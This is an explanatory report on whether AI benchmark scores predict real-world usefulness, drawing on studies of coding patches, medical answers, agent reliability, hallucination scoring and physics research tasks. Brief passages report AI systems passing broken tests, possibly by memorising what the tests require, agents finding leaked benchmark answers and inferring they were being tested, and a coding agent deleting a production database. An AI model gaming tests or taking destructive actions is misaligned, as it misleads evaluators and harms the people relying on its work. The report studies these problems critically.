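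OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a harder replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks had by then risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because some tests were too lenient or because the model had memorized what the tests required.

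### Predicting one benchmark from the others

Audits find faults in benchmarks, but a flawed benchmark can still predict something useful. To look for predictive power, researchers can collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and examine how the scores correlate.

Factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests, assumes that a few hidden quantities, called factors, produce the scores. With one factor, and with each benchmark's scores rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is

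score of model i on benchmark j = λⱼ × fᵢ + noise.

Here fᵢ is the model's level on the hidden factor, and the loading λⱼ is how strongly benchmark j reflects it. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their scores should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analysis estimates the loadings from the observed correlations. When one factor accounts for most of the benchmarks' shared variation, a single number per model reproduces much of the table.

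The factor is not necessarily an ability, however. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard and found a dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for model size. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that the factor explained 72% of the shared variance, and that adjusting every score for the model's parameter count reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and the abilities influence the scores. This statistical model predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than methods that ignore measurement error.

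Developers now seldom publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the 12 benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with software tools. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12.

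The first factor explained 74.5% of the shared variance, and a curve based on release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is wide enough that it may not have fallen at all. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance, which suggests that they mostly measure the same thing as the academic tests.

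Zhu then left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A model's average on those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%. The first factor alone explained only 11%, so the 77% applies to the average, not the dominant factor. The predictors included the other three economic benchmarks, and Zhu did not test whether academic scores alone could predict all four.

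When the average score explains 77% of the variance in a left-out benchmark, the typical prediction error for each model is 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors for two models are independent, the error in the predicted difference between them is 0.67 standard deviations. A buyer would therefore need a predicted gap of about 1.3 standard deviations to be 95% sure that the two models differ on that benchmark. An average score can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but not one strong model from another.

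All of these findings concern how well scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others. GDPval, one of the four economic benchmarks, consists of tasks modelled on professional work, but the set of tasks is fixed and nobody depends on the results. A bank could find that scores on science questions predict τ³-Banking scores very well and still not know how many customers a model would misinform. Zhu notes the same limitation and suggests independent assessments of realistic professional work as the next step.

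### From commonsense tests to related tasks

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether scores on commonsense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks that need similar unstated knowledge. They ran 23 downloadable models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters on four well-known benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They also used a version of each benchmark that other researchers had reworked by filtering out bad questions or paraphrasing the text. The eight other tasks included recognising sarcasm, interpreting indirect requests and tracking what a character wrongly believes.

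The commonsense scores clearly helped predict performance on two of the eight tasks, one on false beliefs and one on following physical changes through a story (TRIP). The researchers fitted a prediction on five families of models and applied it to the sixth. Adding commonsense scores to model size and three unrelated benchmarks raised the variance explained for TRIP from about 4% to 45%. For false beliefs, the prediction was worse than guessing the average without commonsense scores, but explained 48% of the variance with them. A third task, on what a sentence presupposes, showed a smaller gain. Results for three others depended on the scoring method. For sarcasm and for a test of emotions and attitudes in conversation, every prediction was worse than guessing the average.

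The rankings are even less encouraging. A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average. If the 23 models were ranked at random on the task, the expected difference would be (23² − 1) / (3 × 23), or 7.7 places. On average, the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task had just over one model in common.

Reworking the tests did not improve their predictions. Three of the four reworked versions ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception, WinoWhat, is a paraphrase of WinoGrande and predicted less well. Its rank correlation with the false-beliefs task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. Removing bad questions still helps clarify what a test measures, but these results do not support the assumption that a cleaner test predicts better.

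The tasks themselves may explain some of the weak predictions. The test of emotions and attitudes had only 31 items, so a model's score has a standard error of about 9 points, which limits how well any benchmark can predict it. The tasks are also fixed test sets rather than real use. The researchers scored every model by the probability it assigned to each answer option, whereas users read the text a model writes. The models were also all fairly small or old. None of this explains why commonsense tests predict performance well on false-belief tasks and badly on indirect requests, a difference users could not have guessed from the names of the tests.

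### Test results and the judgement of maintainers

Researchers have checked criterion validity by comparing scores on science questions with results on research projects, and MedQA scores with how well ordinary people do when they use the same models. Software is a convenient criterion because the maintainers of each open-source project decide which patches to merge.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. Nearly all the patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged, without knowing whether each patch came from a model or a person.

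The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had originally been merged. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the model patches that passed the tests.

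Some rejections were about style or failure to follow the project's conventions. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of these. In other cases the patch did not solve the problem or broke something else, and the tests missed the error. These errors matter more in high-stakes work, where there may be no maintainer to catch them.

Each model had a single attempt, which put it at a disadvantage because human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. However, the maintainers were lenient in ignoring the usual requirement that a patch come with its own tests. For the models and projects studied, treating the test score as the share of usable patches would have been wrong by 24 to 35 points. The gap could be quite different for current models, since the newest one tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

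### Doctors' ratings of answers to real questions

The result of a similar comparison in medicine is disputed. In June 2026, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two specialised tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the argument that followed.

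The researchers first used 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, another medical benchmark, and had three AI models assess the answers. Peer reviewers objected, and one wrote in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that the design had "fundamental flaws", though the main observation might be correct. The reviewers were particularly worried that the general models had been trained on the benchmark answers. In response, the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians rated the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. Three physicians rated each answer, without knowing its source. The general models beat the specialised tools on both benchmarks and in these ratings.

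The benchmark scores and the physicians' ratings favoured the same type of system, but five systems are too few to estimate how closely the two rankings match in general. The physicians also had no reference standard to check answers against, as UpToDate complained. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that an overall rating favours general models because they are more fluent. If so, the ratings partly measure fluency, which also makes errors hard to spot.

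*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found the opposite. In this study, 149 practising physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and 620 real queries that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence did better than the general models, two of which were newer versions than those in the earlier study. The company had helped develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians. The real queries also came from its own users, who may ask the kinds of questions it handles best. OpenEvidence accuses Oermann's team of a conflict of interest, saying the team had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stands by his team's study and its disclosures.

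The second study is larger, but the first is more independent of the companies whose tools it tested. Neither tracked patient outcomes, and Ghassemi sees too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health. For now, whether benchmarks rank medical systems correctly depends on whose questions are used in the doctors' evaluations.

### Whether rankings transfer when scores do not

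Computer scientist Moritz Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. He has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. One possible reason is that models can keep the same ranking in a new setting even when their scores change, as happened with ImageNet. For example, if every model scores 20 points lower on real work than on the benchmark, the benchmark scores are too high but still rank the models correctly.

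There is good evidence that model rankings carry over when the new setting is another version of the same test. In Reddy and Karmakar's experiment, Qwen3-235B's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 24.5 points on the original questions to 9.4 on the indirect ones, yet all six models kept the same rank. GPT-4o did move from fourth to second on the paraphrased version, but it had generated the paraphrases. Zhu mentions an index built from benchmark scores whose ranking barely changed when its author removed the benchmarks suspected of contamination (the rank correlation was 0.998). Three of the four reworked commonsense tests also largely preserved the original order.

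Rankings transfer much less reliably to a different task, even a related one. In Gevers and Daelemans's study, models moved an average of six places. This is a serious problem for anyone who picks a model for one job by its score on another. It matters less for the broader claim that benchmarks reward progress, because an average over many benchmarks predicts performance on a new one far better than most single commonsense tests predicted performance on the study's eight tasks.

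Benchmarks are also less useful for comparing models with similar scores. In METR's study, maintainers accepted more patches from newer models, which also scored higher on the tests, although the acceptance rate may have risen more slowly than the scores. METR therefore does not advise against using benchmarks to compare models. But Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on similar numbers of tasks (60, 61 and 63 of 95, respectively), and maintainers still found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality than the Claude models' code.

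## Direct tests of consistency, robustness and confidence

Models that pass the same number of tests can differ not only in code quality but also in how consistently they repeat their successes, how well they handle badly worded requests, and how often they indicate uncertainty. Researchers can measure the last three directly by running each task several times, changing the wording, and asking for a confidence estimate.

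### How the Princeton group tests agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton applied their measures of the different parts of reliability to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. The first was the 165-question validation portion of GAIA, whose questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. People typically get more than 90% of them right. The second came from τ-bench, where the agent handles bookings and refunds for a simulated airline customer. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

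Each agent did every task five times. GPT-4o then rewrote the instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations, and the agents repeated the tasks. In further runs, the researchers introduced tool faults and changed data formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount.

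With five runs, a task's consistency score is 0.36 if one result differs from the rest and 0.04 if two do. The researchers also compare the agent's actions between runs. If it searches, opens a file and calculates in one run, then searches, calculates and opens the file in the next, the mix of actions is identical and scores 1. The order scores only 1/3, because two of the three positions must change to make the sequences match. Another measure covers how much cost and time vary.

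The main measure of confidence is the Brier score, defined here as 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that states 90% confidence loses 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails. The overall reliability score is the average of the Brier score, consistency and robustness.

### Whether more accurate agents are more reliable

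Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page with the group's current results, reports accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The group concludes that two years of new models brought steady gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Accuracy and reliability scores are hard to compare directly, because an agent that fails every task every time still gets a perfect score for consistent results. A fairer comparison is the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that closes between the least and the most accurate agent. The share of failed tasks falls from 83% to 20%, or by three quarters, while the shortfall in reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.15, or by half. Reliability therefore improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than it looks from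 the raw scores.

The tracker also allows a direct check of whether accuracy predicts reliability. The last column of the table below gives each measure's correlation with accuracy across the 15 agents, calculated from Princeton's figures.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
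| Telling successes from failures | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same result in repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.12 |

Much of the 0.92 probably comes from overconfidence, which makes it weaker evidence for trusting accuracy than it looks. The least accurate agent has a calibration score of 0.36, meaning an average gap of 64 points between its confidence and its success rate. It succeeds 17% of the time, so this is consistent with an average confidence of about 80%. An agent that always reported 80% confidence would become well calibrated by reaching 80% accuracy, even if it got no better at judging its own work.

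Accuracy correlates much more weakly with the other measures, and with only 15 agents, a correlation below about 0.5 could be due to chance. It barely predicts how well an agent handles rewording. The most accurate agent kept 90% of its accuracy on the reworded tasks, so a score of 80% would drop to about 72%. Another kept only 76%. GPT-4o may have garbled some of the instructions, which would account for part of the loss. Agents handled technical faults better, with 12 of the 15 keeping at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed.

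The most accurate agent scored 0.85 for getting the same result in repeated runs. With five runs per task, that means roughly 16% to 23% of tasks had mixed results. The least accurate agent scored nearly as high, at 0.80, because it failed so consistently. Older accounts of the project make agents look less consistent than they are, because an error in the original formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero.

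Measuring reliability separately from accuracy can be useful because the two can differ in an imperfect model. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would come with accuracy in a perfect model, which would always succeed and could always be certain. But the agent with the highest overall reliability has 74.6% accuracy, and three agents are more accurate. Its reliability lead of 0.01 over the next agent is too small to matter. With 26 tasks, even an accuracy score on τ-bench can have a standard error of about 10 points. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, warns that agent rankings also change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

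### Calibrated confidence that doesn't find the errors

Suppose two perfectly calibrated models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model C reports 70% confidence in every answer. Model D reports 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% confidence in the other 50, of which 25 are right.

A user who has time to check 50 answers will catch many more errors with model D. Checking its 50 less confident answers finds 25 of the 30 errors and leaves 5. Model C's confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, so the user has to pick 50 at random, which finds 15 errors on average and leaves 15.

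Researchers call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones "discrimination". They score it by how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. Model C scores 0.5, which is chance level, and model D scores 0.74.

The most accurate agent in Princeton's tracker scores 0.54. Its calibration score is 0.80 and its Brier score is 0.81, almost exactly what an agent with 80% accuracy would get by claiming to be certain every time. Calibration has clearly improved in newer models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest models. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that the open web makes it harder for an agent to predict which tasks it will fail.

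They measured confidence only by asking the agent afterwards how confident it was. Other methods, such as training a separate program to predict failures, might work better, but ordinary users of commercial models mostly can't apply them. The figures are therefore a fair guide to what those users will get.

### Why scoring only right answers rewards guessing

A model may still give an answer in which it has low confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute this to the way benchmarks score uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA and SWE-bench, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

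If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or a blank earns 0, a model that is 30% sure of an answer should guess, because guessing has an expected score of 0.3 and abstaining scores 0. Even at 1% confidence, guessing scores higher on average. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, the expected score for guessing at 30% confidence is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model should abstain.

The size of the penalty sets the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and charging t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model with confidence p then has an expected score of

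p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point. With 75% it is 3 points, and guessing at 30% confidence has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8.

The effect on a leaderboard can be large. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions, and its best guess on each of the others has a 30% chance of being right. If it abstains on those 40, its accuracy is 60% and it makes no errors. If it guesses, it will, on average, get 12 of them right and 28 wrong. Its accuracy rises to 72%, so it ranks higher. With a penalty of 1 point per error, guessing would score 44 and abstaining would score 60.

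Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few tests for made-up facts will help while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They want the established tests to state confidence thresholds in their instructions. Their proof concerns the best strategy for a test-taker, so how well it explains the behaviour of real models depends on how closely developers train them towards test scores. Penalties for wrong answers also work only if a model's confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Model C, with 70% confidence in every answer, would answer every question at a threshold of 50% and none at 75%.

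### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* already penalises errors. It has 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering, with no answer options to choose from. The net score is the percentage of questions the model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so it uses the penalty of 1 point. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

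wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. In the October results it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of these wrong answers, which people often call guesses, may instead be falsehoods the model learned in training.

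A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. If a is the share of questions it gets right and h is the hallucination rate, the share it gets wrong is h × (1 − a). The net score, as a fraction, is a − h × (1 − a), which gives

a = (net score + h) / (1 + h).

Opus 5.5 gets about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, for a net score of 48. Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, for a net score of 54. Excluding partial answers, about 21% of the answers Opus 5.5 gives are wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's.

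Opus 5.5 is almost 7 points more accurate than Carbon, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Carbon is preferable if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. In high-stakes work, the harm will often be far greater than that.

The hallucination rate can also mislead on its own, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate in September was 1%, from a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

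A model can guess less often without getting fewer answers right. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from the test in October. Contamination seems to have little effect on the new version of the test, since average net scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions.

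Artificial Analysis also accounts for abstention in its main index of models, which gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The model that knows 60 answers in 100 would earn 11 index points by abstaining on the rest and 7.2 by guessing, so at least one prominent ranking no longer rewards it for always guessing.

A model's average fabrication rate can hide the subjects on which it fabricates most. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models were more likely to fabricate information about concepts that were rarer in their training data. Checking answers about thousands of rare concepts is difficult, so *PhantomBench* tests models on concepts that don't exist, where any confident description must be false. Models behaved similarly on these and on rare real concepts. This is a problem for specialists in medicine and law, whose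 work involves many rare terms.

### Twenty attempts at one analysis

All these tests sort answers into a few categories, such as right, wrong and not attempted. Perrett and colleagues instead gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same statistical problem 20 times and measured how far off each attempt was.

The organisers of the 2016 competition behind the experiment took 58 background variables from a real study. They simulated who received a treatment and how each person fared, so they knew the true effect in each dataset. Contestants wrote their scripts from a description, without seeing the data. The error for each dataset is the difference between the estimated and true effects, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. A script's overall error is the square root of its average squared error across datasets.

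The quality of a script depended heavily on the method the model happened to choose. The eight scripts that matched the middling human entries all used causal forests, a machine-learning method, through the ready-made software package grf. The other nine that ran used a weighting method, which the model programmed from scratch. Five of these failed badly, and the other four were worse than most of the experts' entries. One kind of mistake was giving extra weight to the observations with the largest estimation errors.

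The experts chose a wider variety of methods, yet their errors had a standard deviation of only 0.029. The standard deviation for the model's scripts was 709, even with the two worst scripts excluded. Nearly all the scripts also produced 95% intervals that contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. One script came close to 95% only because its intervals were billions of standard deviations wide.

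A prompt that named the grf package would probably have removed most of the variation. Perrett and colleagues reply that writing such a prompt takes statistical expertise, so the result would partly reflect the user's skill. That is a good reason for people without the expertise to be wary, but a team with a statistician could specify the method. The experiment is also too small to show precisely how common the bad failures are, since five in 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 49%.

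### Reliability tests are still benchmarks

The direct tests have some of the same weaknesses as the accuracy scores they are meant to supplement. The Princeton group found that its agents could get GAIA's answers from an input file or from websites that hosted copies. An agent could also have inferred that it was being tested, because a file path contained the benchmark's name. The researchers fixed all three problems before publishing the current figures.

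In τ-bench a language model plays the customer, so booking the wrong flight doesn't affect a real traveler. The tests therefore can't show whether a real customer would notice the mistake, whether an analyst would publish a bad estimate, or how people change their requests once they learn what a system does badly.

A reliability score of 0.87 also does not mean that an agent has an 87% chance of doing its job. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that measuring this probability requires a clear definition of failure, known operating conditions and a known mix of demands, and that agents in open-ended use have none of these. The tests are far too small to rule out rare failures, so an agent that broke no rules on any of the 191 tasks could still have a true violation rate as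 high as 1.6%. By comparison, aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

The Princeton group has not checked its scores against failures in use either. It argues that its measures could have given warning of three known incidents, including one in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database. But it based this claim on accounts of the incidents and did not test the systems involved. A proper check would score a range of agents before deployment and then count how often each failed in use.

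## Tests on scientific research tasks

Researchers can give models pieces of real scientific work to see whether good scores on science questions carry over, though this is less direct than counting failures in use. The results depend heavily on the task. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the physics research calculations in one set right, but succeeded in only 23% of its attempts at whole physics projects.

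### Exam questions and research questions

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on both questions and projects. Panels of experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics started from research projects they cared about and divided them into recurring steps called scenarios, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction. The panels prepared 1,125 questions across 43 scenarios, and kept a question only if they agreed that it was valid and its answer was correct.

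GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, but only 0.75 on the materials questions and 0.60 on the physics questions, though its scores in both fields were the highest of the ten models. Claude models scored highest in biology (0.71) and chemistry (0.60).

Scores varied even more within a field. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients) but 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra. Part of this gap comes from the question format. The retrosynthesis questions offer four options, so guessing earns about 25%, while the NMR questions require the model to write out the whole molecule, with partial credit for a similar one. Some scenarios also have very few questions, and a score based on ten can have a standard error of 16 points. Even so, a chemist could not have predicted the low NMR score from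 GPT-5's 0.86 on GPQA Diamond.

### When questions and projects disagree

Song and colleagues then ran eight projects as loops, using four models. In each loop, the model proposes hypotheses, such as new molecules or equations, and a program tests them by calculation. The model then revises the best candidates and proposes more. The projects included designing proteins and crystals, choosing genes to edit and finding the equations behind a set of data.

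In one project, models searched 1.37 million palladium complexes, each a palladium atom bound to several surrounding molecules, for the one with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field shifts its electrons. Each model saw 20 random complexes with their calculated properties, then proposed ten new ones per round. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 found the best complex within 100 proposals from each of five random starting sets. A hundred random proposals would have about a 1 in 13,700 chance of including it.

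Yet no model did well on the questions about metal complexes. Song and colleagues conclude that detailed knowledge of how structure determines properties matters less here than finding a promising direction to search. The loop lets a model find one because a bad proposal uses up only one calculation and the result helps the model correct course, whereas a wrong answer to a question is final. The questions also tested different knowledge. Some were about oxidation states, for example, but every candidate in the project contained palladium in the same oxidation state. Feedback wasn't enough by itself, since the version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering failed from all five starting sets.

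Retrosynthesis showed the opposite mismatch. Models that had scored well on single steps now had to plan complete routes to 100 difficult molecules, starting from ingredients that chemists can buy. GPT-5 found valid routes to 53 of them, and the older GPT-4o found routes to 60. The best conventional program solved 83. (Each language model had only one run, so GPT-4o's lead over GPT-5 could be luck.)

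Picking a sensible step from four options is much easier than writing a route in which every step has to be valid. Only 29% of the steps GPT-5 proposed were valid. In 59% of its steps, the reaction did not match any in the reference database, and in 28% the model tried to break down a molecule that wasn't on its current list. The second error is a failure to keep track of the molecules, which a question about a single reaction can't test.

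In other projects, question scores predicted results better. Models scored poorly on condensed matter physics questions, and only DeepSeek-R1 beat a simple evolutionary algorithm at finding the lowest-energy state of a system of interacting spins. They scored well on algebra questions and outperformed a widely used program at discovering equations. No model was best at everything. Eight projects and four models are too few to estimate how well question scores predict project results in general, but the two exceptions are large enough that a question score is a poor substitute for testing a model on the project itself.

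### Mistakes that models share

A scientist might hope to catch errors by asking models from several companies and taking the majority answer. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all miss the same questions, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

Song and colleagues found that GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to score well or badly on the same chemistry and physics scenarios, with a correlation above 0.8 between any two models. This might only mean that some scenarios are harder for all models. More worryingly, all four made the same mistake on 4 of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, so no vote among them could have scored above 82% on that set. If each model had independently missed a quarter of the questions, the expected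 number missed by all four would be about 0.1.

Song and colleagues say the likely cause is that companies train their models on similar data with similar objectives. They did not test majority voting, but they expect it to help little on the hardest questions. More computation may help more, since GPT-5 Pro, which cost 12 times as much to run as GPT-5, correctly answered nine especially difficult questions that all the other models got wrong.

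All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. Song and colleagues reported that larger models and longer reasoning were bringing smaller gains, but progress since then has been fast, at least in physics calculations.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* found that the best models failed to solve most of its research-level problems. Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 research problems with unpublished answers. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46.

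Specialists wrote the problems, mostly by changing a calculation from one of their recent papers enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. In one problem, the solver has to redo a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime for four dimensions, which involves finding the paper, adapting its equations and writing a program to solve them numerically. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. None of the 50 problems is a major open question, and Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" research.

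Astra seemed at first to have failed several more problems, but when the specialists rechecked these, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Rechecking only the apparent failures can raise a score but not lower it. This bias is probably small here, because a wrong answer is unlikely to match an incorrect reference solution when the answer is a long decimal number.

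Each agent had only one run, and with 49 successes out of 50, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 89%. Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and its wording was somewhat imprecise.

Wrong answer keys are common in physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or answers, 95 to faulty grading and only 19 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although it equals the answer key's √6P/18.

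The fairest comparison uses 50 questions in condensed matter theory. The physicists reviewed all of them, repaired 29 and removed one, and the model's score then rose from 61% to 87%. On four of the other benchmarks, they reviewed only the questions that the model had missed every time and dropped the faulty ones, which favours the model.

These results suggest that some errors shared by strong models from competing companies may instead be mistakes in the answer key. Song and colleagues' panels reviewed every answer, but that may not rule out such mistakes, because the specialists who wrote for Chandra and colleagues did the same.

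### When a score carries over

A physicist has three main reasons to expect the 98% score to hold for calculations like those in *TheoPhysEval*.

The problems are well defined, so solving one in the test is nearly the same as solving one at work, which isn't true of MedQA's ready-made cases. The answers can be checked, which makes the score more trustworthy and lets a physicist test a result in use, for example by seeing whether it reduces to a known formula in a simple case. Because the answers were unpublished, the agents could not look them up, and contamination is less of a concern than with older benchmarks. Contamination is still possible, since some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

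Chandra and colleagues kept problems that agents could solve because they wanted a representative set. A benchmark that discards every problem current models can solve will underestimate their success rate on ordinary work.

The agents did almost as well without internet access. Astra solved 46 problems offline and 49 online, and Opus solved 46 either way. They had evidently memorised much of the physics literature, including formulas that a person would have to look up. Access to papers could also cause mistakes. On one problem, Opus used starting data from a related paper instead of the data in the question, which it didn't do offline.

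A well-defined question is the hardest condition to meet in practice. Ansari and colleagues found missing assumptions in questions that experts had written for publication. One question left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. A physicist typing a quick request will probably omit such details more often and get a correct answer to a slightly different question than the one intended.

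### From a calculation to a whole project

Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in theoretical physics, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something to calculate. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests more of this process with 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. An AI agent gets a short brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It then has up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper.

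A run passes only if its numerical results are correct and it meets every requirement that the task's author considers essential to scientific validity. A program checks the numbers, and another AI agent checks the other requirements. You and colleagues ran each agent three times per task. Their 22 models included the five that Chandra and colleagues tested, so the two studies' results for those five can be compared.

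| Model | Calculations solved | Projects with correct numbers | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 42% | 7.1% | 4.2% |

The calculation scores separate the two strong models from the three weaker ones, but don't predict the order within each group. Gemini 3.8 Flash was third on calculations but passed no projects. The differences between Astra and Opus are within the margin of error on both tests. No model's calculation score is close to the share of projects it passed.

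Faulty grading explains little of the drop. Physicists read all 168 runs that Astra made at a slightly lower effort setting and overturned 9 of its 143 failures, or 6%. By contrast, Ansari and colleagues had attributed 94% of the apparent errors they reviewed to the benchmarks or their graders. The project scores do not show how agents compare with people, because no physicist attempted a project in ten hours. The original projects took about 270 days on average.

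The reviewers attributed 48% of Astra's failures to insufficiently rigorous reasoning, 34% to poor physical intuition and 27% to weak use of the literature, with some runs in more than one category. Missing knowledge of physics was seldom the problem. In a typical lapse of rigour, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check passed. For example, an agent might test its analysis on simulated data that contain the same mistake.

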